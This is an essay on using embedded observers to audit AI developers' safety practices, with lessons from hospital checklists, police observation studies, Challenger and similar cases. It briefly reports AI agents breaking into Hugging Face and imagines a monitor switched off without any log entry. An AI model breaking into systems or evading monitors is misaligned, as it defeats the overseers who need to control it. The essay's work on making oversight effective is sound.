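Many hospitals use a surgical safety checklist, a short list of points that the team is supposed to confirm aloud before, during and after an operation. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter, Hawkins et al., 2012) reports a study of the checklist at an American children's hospital. Observers watched 142 operations and noted which of the 13 items due before the first cut the team carried out. The hospital's own data showed full compliance in all 142. The observers saw no team complete all 13 items, and the average was four.

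Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist, not staff deliberately falsifying records. A team that included Levy later tested a series of changes to how a hospital used its list (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014, *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist*). Everyone had expected the surgeon to run the checklist, but nobody had specified what the surgeon was meant to do, according to a summary by the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2014). An auditor who saw only the original records would have found nothing to fix. The hospital let staff adapt the list, defined its terms and standardised the procedure, and adherence rose from 30% to 96% of operations over two years.

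One hospital is a small base for a general conclusion, and observers in some other hospitals have found teams completing more of the list. But the problem also appeared in Colorado, where hospitals reported that using a checklist was standard practice. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which trained team members recorded what happened in 854 operations at ten hospitals. Compliance fell short and differed between surgical specialties. A statewide survey had already indicated that use was inconsistent. So a survey, which costs much less than observing 854 operations, can sometimes reveal a gap between reported and actual practice, even if it's less help in measuring it.

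A safety review at an AI company can produce the same sort of record, a box that a busy person ticks to get to the next step. But AI companies are easier to audit from records than operating theatres, because most of their work happens on computers and leaves traces automatically. An auditor with the access logs could check whether the person who signed off a safety report had opened it, when, and for how long. For work like that, a good document audit might catch much of what Levy's observers caught. The logs would not show whether the reader understood the report or felt able to object to it.

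Records can also be wrong even when everyone fills them in conscientiously. A national programme in England required intensive care units to report each month how many patients developed bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) observed 17 of these units for about 855 hours in total, and did 93 interviews there and 29 by telephone. They found that the reported rates reflected local interpretation as much as a common standard, because the units differed in which patients they counted, how they collected the data, when they sent blood for testing and what their laboratories did with it.

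If two units have equally infected patients, but one sends blood to the laboratory at every fever while the other waits for clearer signs, the first will find and report more infections. Its extra care will make it look more dangerous. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, an ethnography of the same programme, gives the average starting rate in the first group of adult units as 3.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use. The American programme on which the English one was modelled started at 7.7. The English units may well have been safer, but we can't tell by how much from figures collected in such different ways.

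Penalties and reputations had come to depend on these rates. The fieldwork suggested that staff were mostly doing their best with definitions they found messy and subjective, rather than manipulating the figures, a suspicion Dixon-Woods (2013) notes in *What counts?*. The Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013) concluded that the inconsistencies were bad enough to undermine comparisons between organisations, and urged caution about attaching rewards or penalties to the figures.

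AI developers are likely to face the same problem when outsiders ask them for numbers. Two companies might both report how many serious alerts their monitors raised last quarter, or what share of computing power went to safety research, but mean different things by "serious" and "safety". AAL-4 promises to rule out deception, but that alone wouldn't make the figures comparable. Someone would have to examine how each company counted. An observer could do this, but so could an auditor who asked each company's staff to classify the same fifty alerts and compared the answers.

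Some violations leave no record to check. For *Suspect Searches* (Gould and Mastrofski, 2004), observers rode along with police officers in a medium-sized American city and described 115 searches of suspects in detail. People with legal training then compared each description with what the US Constitution allows and judged 34 of the searches, about 30%, unconstitutional. In 31 of these 34, the officers made no arrest and issued no charge or citation, so there was no court case in which a judge could have examined the search. A review of court files would therefore have missed about nine in ten of the violations. The study covers one city, and other lawyers might dispute its legal judgements, but they would have to dispute many of them to close the gap between what the observers found and what court files could show.

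An AI company's incident log has a similar weakness, since it contains only problems that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. If a researcher switches off a monitor for an afternoon to finish an experiment, and switches it back on before anything goes wrong, the lapse may never appear in the log.

All of this evidence concerns routine work that happens many times a day. Observers at an AI company could collect similar numbers on how staff handle alerts, review code or run tests. Major model releases are much less frequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one roughly every 110 days, so an observer who stayed for six months would see one or two. That may be enough to notice something alarming, but not to calculate a rate.

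### What complete records can reveal

The best-known study of a safety decision under pressure, about the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, had no observer. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

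In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used archives and later interviews to reconstruct how NASA came to launch the shuttle. She found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, contrary to the usual explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Over several years, engineers and managers had seen unexpected damage to the booster seals on flights that came back safely, and each time they had formally accepted a little more of it as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People hope embedded observers will produce findings like this, but Vaughan reached hers largely from documents.

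However, the paperwork was exceptional. NASA documented its engineering reviews in great detail, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident collected more than 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed more than 160 people. Nobody could withhold a file because it was commercially sensitive. By contrast, according to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research had six days on site for the inquiry after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they handed a good part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

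Vaughan had a full archive but at first misread NASA's many waivers as signs of misconduct, because they looked like permission to break safety rules. Vaughan later learned that a waiver was a normal procedure with its own reviews and signatures. An auditor who found a list of approved exceptions at an AI company could make the same mistake, or the opposite one of assuming that an exception is harmless because someone signed it.

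Archives also tend to lack the small objections that people make aloud. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns* drew on about 910 hours of fieldwork in 19 English intensive care units and interviews with 98 staff. The observers recorded what happened when one staff member challenged another over something that might harm a patient. The challenge was often only a reminder, a joke or a sharp word at the bedside. Such exchanges would not normally reach an incident report, but they affect whether people speak up when the stakes are higher.

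Still, Vaughan's study weakens the claim that only an observer can learn how an organisation makes decisions. If a government could compel an AI developer to hand over complete records and let investigators question its staff, the investigators might learn as much about one decision as an observer would have, and perhaps more. Vaughan knew from hindsight which of thousands of technical decisions to study. An observer at NASA in 1984 might have sat through a review of the damaged seals and thought it a model of careful procedure. But most of the archive Vaughan used became available only because seven people had died, too late to help anyone before the launch.

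### Whether social scientists can judge technical claims

Fieldwork cannot verify claims about what a model does. A sociologist who sits in on a meeting about a training run may not know whether the engineers are right. No amount of observation will enable them to determine whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or whether the company's test for that was any good.

A lack of technical expertise matters much less for checking the other kinds of claim. Reading a company's rules and tracing who can overrule whom takes little knowledge of machine learning, and Gomez and colleagues note that established methods for auditing governance need few specialised technical tools. For claims about practice, the expertise needed depends on the question. In surgery, for example, an observer can learn fairly quickly to recognise whether a team has confirmed a patient's name before an operation,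 but deciding whether a skipped item put the patient in danger takes a clinician.

Earlier studies dealt with this by dividing the work. Gould and Mastrofski's observers described each search in enough detail for someone with legal training to decide later whether it was legal. The team that studied infection counts included both social scientists and Julian Bion, a specialist in intensive care medicine. Biffl and several of the checklist researchers were surgeons, which suggests that technical experts can observe their own field well once they decide to watch the work and not just the results. It is unclear whether they would have worked out why honest people counted infections differently.

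At an AI company, the hardest cases would be those in which conduct and technical judgement are hard to separate, because neither a sociologist nor an engineer could fully assess them alone. Suppose a senior engineer tells a meeting that forty alerts from the night before were all false alarms, and everyone moves on. A sociologist might notice that nobody asked how the engineer knew, and that a junior colleague started to speak and stopped. An engineer on the observing team could check a sample of the alerts. If the alerts really were false, the silence might reflect earned trust. If several were real, the observing engineer would have found a failure in the monitoring, and the sociologist's observations would begin to explain it.

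Several of the 2026 proposals would allow a mixed team. The AI Evaluator Forum calls for several organisations and wants them to be free to say where their conclusions differ. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia where one organisation lacks the range of expertise needed, and Charnock and colleagues expect broader assessments to need several organisations. But Brundage and colleagues list expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and do not mention fieldwork. A mixed team would also be larger, slower to set up and harder to keep confidential, and a company might reasonably ask why a sociologist needs to know about an unreleased model.

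## How observers get in and who can limit their access

No law yet requires AI developers to let researchers sit in on their meetings, so a company can refuse. Social scientists have always depended on this kind of permission. In other workplaces, people have limited what observers saw long after the organisation had let them in, and the organisations that agreed to be observed were often unusual.

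### From the first request to the last day

In the early 1980s the sociologist Robert Jackall wanted to study how American managers decide what is right and wrong at work. Jackall (2009), in *Moral Mazes Redux*, recalled gathering material at 36 corporations that "ultimately denied" him full field access, so he learned something about at least some of them before they turned him down. *Moral Mazes*, published in 1988, rests mainly on a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm, along with case studies of 18 whistleblowers. Kirkus Reviews noted his trouble getting in and judged the book stronger on depth than on breadth.

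His findings help to explain the refusals. Managers tended to turn ethical questions into public relations problems and to judge decisions by how they looked to the outsiders who mattered. To such a manager, letting a stranger study the company's ethics offers a lot of risk and very little benefit. AI developers in 2026 have more to gain, because announcing an observer can itself improve a company's reputation. That makes them more likely to agree, but they could still limit what the observer sees.

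A request for access usually succeeds because somebody inside the organisation vouches for the researcher. This sponsor may later be promoted, fall out of favour or leave. In 1999 Peter Moskos, a graduate student in sociology at Harvard, arranged to follow recruits through the Baltimore police academy. The commissioner who had approved the project left just as Moskos was starting, and the new leadership would not honour the arrangement. Jackall observed that standards set by the head of a large organisation typically last only as long as that leader does, and a leader's promise of access probably lasts no longer. Anthropic's chief executive made the company's commitment to embedded evaluators in an essay, and a successor could drop it.

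A written agreement can offer some protection by naming the places, systems and people an observer may approach, setting a minimum stay, requiring a reason for each refusal and specifying who can end the arrangement. Anyone with the power to end it is a gatekeeper, someone who can grant, limit or withdraw access. AI companies and their observers have no agreed standards to start from, according to both OpenAI's spokesperson and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

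Security makes the terms of access harder to draft. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards that other industries use with outside assessors, including accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms, escorts, and a rule that assessors see only what their role requires. These make sense for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it. But restricting access by role suits an observer badly, because nobody can list in advance which conversations will matter. The paper also recommends a liaison to coordinate the visit, which saves everyone time, but a liaison who arranges every meeting also decides whom the observer meets.

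After a company admits an observer, the observer still needs permission from each team. A police chief can order a station to accept a researcher, but a sergeant decides which car the researcher rides in. Similarly, a project lead at an AI company might hold the important discussion over lunch without the observer, send the invitation late, or say that this week is unusually busy. Any of these could be innocent, but an observer who logs every request, the answer and the delay can at least check whether teams tend to say they are busy just before launches.

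Hosts can also end an observer's access. The French anthropologist Didier Fassin spent about fifteen months between 2005 and 2007 with police patrols in the suburbs of Paris, where he saw long stretches of boredom broken by aggressive stops of young men, mostly from ethnic minorities. The authorities later refused his request for further access. He still published what he had seen, in *La Force de l'ordre* (2011), but he could not find out whether another district was different or whether anything had changed. Hosts can also withdraw only part of the access, as Anthropic did when it dropped METR's planned check on how it divided its computing power.

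### Joining, hiding and entering by law

Researchers who can't get permission to observe an organisation have sometimes joined it instead. When Baltimore's new police leadership challenged Moskos to become a real officer, he went through the academy, patrolled the city's Eastern District for about fourteen months and described the work in *Cop in the Hood* (2008). Rosa Brooks, a law professor at Georgetown University, became a reserve officer in Washington in 2016, an armed, part-time volunteer with the power to arrest people. She published *Tangled Up in Blue* in 2021.

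Researchers who join an organization see what their colleagues see and are hard to exclude. They also learn what the job feels like, which interviews convey poorly. But as police officers, Moskos and Brooks had to answer calls, follow orders and make arrests, and they mostly saw policing from the bottom of the hierarchy. A social scientist who took an engineering or policy job at an AI company would face the same limits, and their contract would probably forbid publication. Joining would work as an audit only if the company agreed at the start to let the researcher publish, so the researcher would still need its permission.

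Simon Holdaway, a British police officer, took a university degree, returned to the force as a sergeant and secretly studied his colleagues for about two years in the 1970s. He published *Inside the British Police* in 1983. He didn't ask permission because he believed that senior officers would have blocked or restricted an open study, and that the power of the police justified a secret one. His colleagues kept talking as they normally did, but they had no chance to refuse, and Holdaway had to supervise officers while privately making notes on them.

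Covert research at an AI developer would be much harder to defend. The researcher would probably have to break a confidentiality agreement, and would look to the company just like a spy sent by a competitor or a foreign government. If one covert researcher were exposed, staff could also become suspicious of every open observer who came afterwards. California protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but that protection wouldn't cover somebody who took a job to write a book about it.

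Observers with a legal right of entry need neither permission nor disguise. Britain gives this right to members of the volunteer boards that monitor its prisons and immigration removal centres. They may enter at any time, go anywhere in the building and speak to anyone held there. They need no professional training in prisons or immigration, which makes them a useful comparison for social scientists observing a technical company.

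The abuse at Brook House, a removal centre beside Gatwick Airport, shows how little such a right can achieve alone. In 2017 a custody officer there secretly filmed colleagues abusing detainees, and the BBC broadcast the footage. A public inquiry later found credible evidence of 19 incidents within five months that could have breached the ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The monitoring board had the right to go anywhere in the centre but had not uncovered the abuse. Its members came as visitors, while the officer worked whole shifts with colleagues who saw him as one of them. The law can make managers admit an observer, but staff can still change how they behave in front of a visitor. They are more likely to get used to inspectors who work permanently at a site, as those at American nuclear plants do.

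### Why willing hosts may be unusual

When access is voluntary, hosts choose whether to appear in the evidence. Suppose ten companies make the same safety promise and only four keep it. If three of those four and one of the other six admit observers, the observers will find the promise kept at three of the four companies they visit. Readers would get the wrong idea about the industry even if every report were accurate.

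In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. They watched air traffic controllers, the electricity company PG&E and the crews of US Navy aircraft carriers. On the carriers, they found that the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations if they saw a danger, and that in a crisis authority tended to move to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank.

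The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually. He and the political scientist Scott Sagan objected that the Berkeley team had picked organisations with good safety records, which revealed little about why others fail. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined the American nuclear weapons system, which looked like another success because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. In the archives, Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence. The sabotage alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop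 them.

The Berkeley researchers replied that they had never called their organisations typical or immune to accidents. They wanted to know how people do very difficult work well, so it was reasonable to study those who seemed to be doing it. This is a fair defence of their research, but it doesn't apply to auditing, where the question is whether a particular company keeps its word and how many others do. Good records also go out of date, and admitting observers once doesn't guarantee a company's later conduct. PG&E, which had admitted the Berkeley researchers, pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that one of its power lines had started. Three decades had passed since the fieldwork, too long for the fire to discredit it.

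Companies that admit observers could have either more or less to hide than those that decline. OpenAI announced its embedded assessments four months after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a company in that position may admit outsiders to win back trust. Nobody can measure this selection bias while the companies that decline remain unobserved, so what observers learn at Anthropic and OpenAI can't be assumed to apply to xAI or to developers in China.

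Amodei's November essay gives a related reason for making outside checks compulsory. Even if most developers behave safely, he wrote, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. A voluntary scheme is most likely to miss that company. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's line alongside his warning against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves.

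### Social scientists inside laboratories

The closest precedent for embedding social scientists with the developers of a powerful new technology comes from biology. In 2006 the US National Science Foundation began funding SynBERC, a Berkeley-led centre where several universities worked to make living cells easier to engineer. The plan included research on the social side of the science, and the anthropologist Paul Rabinow led a team that worked alongside the biologists. He hoped that biologists and anthropologists would define problems together, rather than anthropologists only commenting on finished results, and that this would change how the science was done.

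Safety became one of the main disagreements. Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett thought ordinary laboratory rules dealt mostly with accidents involving known organisms. They wanted the centre to prepare for deliberate misuse and unforeseen dangers as well. By their account in *Designing Human Practices* (2012), most of the scientists showed little interest, and nothing in a biologist's career rewarded time spent on the subject. By 2011 Drew Endy, a bioengineer, had replaced Rabinow as the team's leader.

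The biologists had reasonable objections too. Their laboratories already followed biosafety rules and worked largely with harmless strains of bacteria and yeast. They had a funder to satisfy and wanted guidance they could apply at the bench, but much of the anthropologists' writing used a specialised philosophical vocabulary. The fullest account of the dispute comes from the anthropologists, who lost it, and it doesn't establish that any SynBERC laboratory was unsafe. It may be true both that the centre's planning had a gap, as the anthropologists argued, and that the biologists could use little of their advice.

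Funding from an outside body got the anthropologists access, but it gave them no power over what the scientists did next. Nobody had to answer their concerns in writing, and the centre could change who led their work. Because they were both partners in the project and critics of it, a scientist who found their criticism unhelpful could reasonably say they were failing to do their job. An observer at an AI company would be in a stronger position with one clear task, to investigate and report, and a right to a written reply.

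Erik Fisher, of Arizona State University, tried a more modest form of partnership. His programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research, began in 2009 and placed doctoral students from the social sciences and humanities in about twenty laboratories in several countries, generally for twelve weeks each. The student regularly met with a researcher to discuss a decision the researcher was facing. They went through the opportunity, the relevant considerations, the alternatives and the possible consequences of each. A chemist choosing a catalyst, for example, might start by comparing yields and end by asking how the laboratory would dispose of the waste.

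Fisher and his colleagues reported that such conversations led some researchers to change their experiments and their safety practices. The laboratories had reason to continue the conversations because the visitors helped them with choices they had to make anyway. But the visitors supplied much of the evidence of success, and they worked with scientists who had agreed to take part. The programme looks more promising than SynBERC as a way to improve decisions. It is much less suitable for verification, because someone who has helped a team reach a decision is badly placed to tell the public whether it was sound. A company could sensibly use social scientists for both purposes, as long as different people did each.

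### What the law requires of AI developers

European rules already cover outside access, though mainly to models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues note that the code doesn't define what that means in practice, and propose three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only question a model and read its answers, and they get minimal information about how the company built it. At the highest, they can examine and retrain the model, and they get comprehensive information. Even the highest level covers only model testing and would not let evaluators sit in when staff discuss the results.

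The AI Act itself is binding, and it lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it on the Commission's behalf. An expert with that mandate wouldn't depend on a sponsor's goodwill for access. But the power is designed for investigating a model or a suspected breach of the law, rather than for placing an observer with a safety team for six months.

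California's SB 53, passed in 2025, leaves more to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators to assess a new model's catastrophic risks. A company that used none can apparently comply by disclosing that. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law gives an observer a right to work inside a company. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents regular use of independent evaluators as a step beyond both laws.

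Illinois went further than California and New York in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that builds on their models (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Of the three states' laws, it comes closest to requiring embedded observation, because an embedded observer would also study practices. But an annual audit may consist mostly of documents and interviews, and the surgical checklists that hospitals recorded as complete show the risk of relying on those.

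Amodei's outline for federal legislation would close much of the gap. It would require all frontier companies to give evaluators "roughly employee-like access", and the evaluators would judge whether safety practices are adequate and "verify that they operate as described" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, supports this part of Amodei's essay but thinks the essay as a whole doesn't go far enough. Verifying that practices operate as described involves checking what staff do, so it could justify having an observer present while they work. But "roughly" would cause disputes in a statute. OpenAI and its critics have already spent weeks disagreeing about what employee-like access means, and a company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer the narrowest reading. A useful law would list meetings, internal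 messages and private conversations with staff as things evaluators can access, and set a deadline for companies to answer requests.

It would also need a penalty for refusing. The political communication scholar David Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison with banking in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that bank regulators have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties. That goes a little too far, since METR changed what the public knew about Anthropic's research without any penalties. But Anthropic wanted METR there, and Karpf's point holds for a company that doesn't want observers. Amodei's November outline partly addresses this, because it would also let the government block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

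It is unclear whether Congress will pass anything like this. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. States could then experiment with embedded observers even if Congress required only audits.

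Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, has proposed a way to start without waiting for a law. The White House would tell the leading developers that it wants independent evaluators permanently inside them. A few people from an outside organisation would read the company's internal messages and logs, eat in its cafeteria and ask to talk to executives. They could contact officials directly if something looked dangerous, and would investigate incidents when the government asked. Leicht wants them to watch the whole company because the most important decisions, such as how to set up a training run, may come long before there is a finished model to test.

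Leicht favors outsiders over officials because, he argues, the government lacks enough skilled people, its departments are competing for control of AI policy, and employees would probably stop posting in a message channel once an intelligence officer joined it. He also thinks placing government staff inside private companies would be too intrusive. The evaluators would have no power to give orders, so the government would have to decide separately on any action.

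Leicht's proposal describes the daily work of observation more fully than the others, and it could begin soonest. Its legal footing is weak, which Leicht acknowledges by saying he would prefer legislation. Companies would comply because they feared annoying the administration, so observers would depend on a sponsor in the White House instead of one in the company. Moskos lost his place when a police commissioner left, and observers who owed their access to a phone call could likewise lose it when an official moved on, or when a company's chief executive got on better with the president than they did.

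## How observers turn daily work into evidence

An observer inside a company will see more in a week than anyone could write down, so they have to decide which meetings to attend, what to record and how to tell a pattern from a single memorable event. If they decide these things casually, the company can fairly dismiss their report as a collection of anecdotes. Social scientists have developed procedures to prevent this, and police researchers have tested some of them on a large scale.

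### From a day's notes to a finding

Suppose an observer wants to know how staff at an AI company review a model before its release. The observer first lists the places where reviewing happens, such as scheduled meetings, chat channels and the desks of the people who run the tests, then chooses which to visit and when. An observer who goes only where staff invite them will mostly see the meetings that staff are happy to show an outsider.

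The observer then follows people through their working day, which researchers call shadowing, and takes brief notes as reminders. They write the full account that evening, while they can still remember each meeting clearly. Good notes separate what happened from the observer's interpretation. For example, "The chair asked for concerns, waited about three seconds and moved on" is an observation, while "The chair didn't want to hear any concerns" is an interpretation. It could be wrong, since the chair may have been running late.

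After a few weeks the researcher codes the notes, which means labelling passages with tags such as "objection raised" or "launch date mentioned". The researcher can then easily find every objection and compare them. The comparison might suggest that reviewers keep quiet once the company has announced a launch date. The researcher should then look for contrary cases, meetings where somebody objected after the announcement. If there were only two, and both objections were about problems engineers could fix in a day, the explanation changes. Reviewers may be raising the problems they think they can solve and keeping quiet about the others, which is arguably more worrying.

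Records and interviews provide a further check. The calendar shows whether a meeting was cut short, and people who attended can say what they thought was going on. A police study, *Citizen interviews organizational feedback and police community relations decisions* (1971), interviewed a sample of the citizens whose encounters with officers its observers had watched. At an AI company, the engineer whose test results were under discussion may remember the meeting differently from the person who chaired it.

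Finally, a second researcher codes some of the same notes without seeing the first one's codes. Simple agreement between them can be misleading when the event is rare. Suppose two researchers code the same 100 meetings and each finds an objection in ten. They agree on 90 meetings overall, but on only five of the 15 in which at least one of them found an objection. If each had assigned ten objections at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 meetings. Their score on Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance, is 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They need a clearer definition of an objection before they continue counting.

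### Open-ended and systematic observation

Ethnographers decide much of what to look for after they arrive. Mastrofski, Parks and colleagues (1998) write in *Systematic Observation of Public Police* that this suits exploring a subject and forming hypotheses, but makes the hypotheses harder to test. In systematic observation, researchers define the events, write the questions and draw the sample before fieldwork starts. Reiss's main insight was that observers could record what they had just seen on something like a survey questionnaire.

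The two methods fail in different ways. An ethnographer might discover that engineers have a private joke about a safety test nobody trusts, which a form designed in advance would have no box for. But the ethnographer did not choose meetings in a way that would allow them to estimate how often staff relied on that test. An auditor would do well to spend the first few weeks on open-ended observation and use what they learn to design the form. Reiss's steps also included a preliminary period of direct observation.

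### Reiss's observers in three cities

Reiss carried out his 1966 study for President Lyndon Johnson's crime commission. Black and Reiss's report to the commission, *Studies of Crime and Law Enforcement in Major Metropolitan Areas*, describes seven weeks of observation that summer by 36 observers, divided equally among Boston, Chicago and Washington. The observers rode with officers for eight-hour shifts (Reiss, *Police and the Public*, 1971).

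Reiss chose the places deliberately and the shifts at random. The three police departments differed in size and organisation, according to the data's archive record (Reiss, 2005, *Patterns of Behavior in Police and Citizen Transactions*). He took two precincts each in Boston and Chicago and four in Washington, all with fairly high crime rates so that the observers would have plenty to record. Within a precinct, every patrol unit had the same chance of selection. The shift from late afternoon to midnight was weighted as heavily as the other two shifts combined, and the observers worked somewhat more often from Thursday to Saturday. Researchers can oversample busy periods like these if they correct for it when they estimate rates for the whole week.

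The observers recorded 5,360 times when officers went to deal with something. In 28% of these, the officers didn't deal with any citizen, for instance because the suspect had fled or nobody answered the door. That leaves about 3,860 encounters. The figure usually quoted from the study is 37 cases of excessive force in 3,826 encounters, or just under 1%.

Reiss (1968), in *Police brutality*, nevertheless described such violence as "far from rare". Both descriptions can be right, because a district where police had 100 encounters a day would see roughly one case of excessive force daily at that rate. Many of the observed encounters were with victims, witnesses and people asking for help, so the rate among suspects must have been higher.

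A lone observer would have learned much less. The 37 cases average about one for each of the 36 observers. If the cases had been spread among them at random, about a third of the observers would have seen none in seven weeks and could truthfully have reported that they never saw the police use excessive force.

The observers also recorded conduct that police files would probably miss. Radio dispatches accounted for 81% of the occasions, and supervisors could follow those up because the department knew about them. In another 14%, officers acted on something they had seen themselves, and they largely controlled whether the department heard about it. Black and Reiss pointed out that officers therefore tended to have the most discretion where their superiors could monitor them least. The observers also saw officers deliberately ignore 11 people who tried to flag them down, which the officers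 would be unlikely to report. Nine of the 11 people were Black, but 11 cases are too few to establish discrimination.

Reiss's observers covered high-crime precincts in three cities over one summer, so their data can't provide a national rate. They were not allowed to question citizens, so they couldn't determine the social class of about a third of the people they described. Still, other researchers could see how Reiss had selected the shifts and what he had left out, and could design a better study.

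### Thirty years of refinement

Reiss helped with one of the later studies, the Project on Policing Neighborhoods, which sent observers out with patrol officers and their supervisors in Indianapolis in 1996 and in St Petersburg, Florida, in 1997. The team also interviewed officers and telephoned residents, according to the archive record by Mastrofski, Parks and colleagues (2007), *Project on Policing Neighborhoods in Indianapolis, Indiana, and St. Petersburg, Florida, 1996-1997*.

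Most of the observers were students, who trained for a semester and went on five practice rides before the fieldwork began. The project gave them exact definitions. An encounter with a citizen, for example, had to involve at least a minute of conversation, three verbal exchanges or some physical contact. After each shift the observer wrote an account, often 15 or 20 single-spaced pages long, then answered a long computerised questionnaire about the same events. They had to finish both before going out again. Supervisors compared the account with the answers and resolved contradictions while the observer could still remember the shift.

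The sampling rules also protected the project from police influence. Mastrofski and colleagues warn that without strict rules about where and when observers work, a shift supervisor might put them with "the officer least likely to discredit the unit". A manager at an AI company could do the same by suggesting an especially well-run team, but an observer with a list of randomly selected meetings would have a polite reason to decline.

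To test reliability, the researchers showed every observer the same videos of police incidents and compared their answers. In the field, they compared the observers' timings with police records where they could, and looked for observers whose data differed oddly from everyone else's. They also surveyed the observers' attitudes at the start and end of the job, in case their opinions of the police were affecting what they wrote down. Observers agreed more easily on whether an officer had handcuffed someone than on whether the handcuffing was justified, so most questions were factual. These checks cannot catch a mistake that every observer learned in training. Later researchers can recalculate rates from the coded answers in the public archive, but the archive leaves out the written accounts, so they can't check whether an observer coded a particular encounter correctly.

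*Systematic Observation of Public Police* uses figures from several unnamed departments to show what observation can add to official files. In one department, officers documented fewer than half of their encounters with the public, and only about one in ten of those that they or a citizen on the street had started. Officers reported nearly every blow they struck, but fewer than half of their searches and fewer than half of the people at whom they had drawn a gun. These figures are illustrations chosen by Mastrofski and colleagues, so they don't show how well American police in general kept records. But gaps like these would distort any study that relied on those records. *Measuring the Amount of Force Used*, which drew on two-page forms that officers filled in themselves, acknowledges missing cases in which police used force but made no arrest.

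Each eight-hour shift of observation required at least another full day of data entry, so a full-time observer could manage two or two and a half shifts a week. Three field supervisors and a data manager could check the work of about 22 observers. In 1996, salaries alone came to $280 a shift, even at student rates. Mastrofski and colleagues concluded that the method was better suited to special studies than to routine monitoring. Cost may be one reason it remains uncommon. In *Systematic social observation of police decision-making*, Schulenberg (2014) describes the method's use in Canada and notes that most research on police discretion still relies on official records or qualitative fieldwork.

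At the same pace, an embedded observer would complete at most about 65 days of observation in six months, so a six-month placement provides much less observation than it may appear to.

### A running record of AI development

Yung-Hsuan Wu, a researcher at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, applied ethnography to AI auditing in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024). Wu argues that audits of AI ethics usually start from a fixed list of principles and take place after developers have finished the model. In one such audit, of the drug company AstraZeneca, the auditor broke the principle of fairness into statements, including one about using "robust, inclusive datasets", and looked for support for each in interviews and company documents. This approach can miss problems that nobody put on the list and options that developers considered and dropped.

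From October to December 2023, Wu studied a small AI laboratory in Belgrade that belongs to a Swiss-Maltese foundation supporting diplomats from small and developing states. The laboratory was building a system to transcribe and summarise international conferences and answer questions about them. Wu visited Belgrade twice, joined team meetings online, recorded meetings and interviews with the participants' consent, looked at code, and kept notes on events separate from personal reflections.

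The fieldwork traced technical choices back to particular people. The foundation's director had wanted a "knowledge management system" since writing a master's thesis in 1992, so the laboratory built a chain of models instead of a single summarising tool. A linguist taught the developers to divide conversations into questions and answers, and a debater taught them to look for arguments and supporting facts. Their advice influenced what the system included in its summaries.

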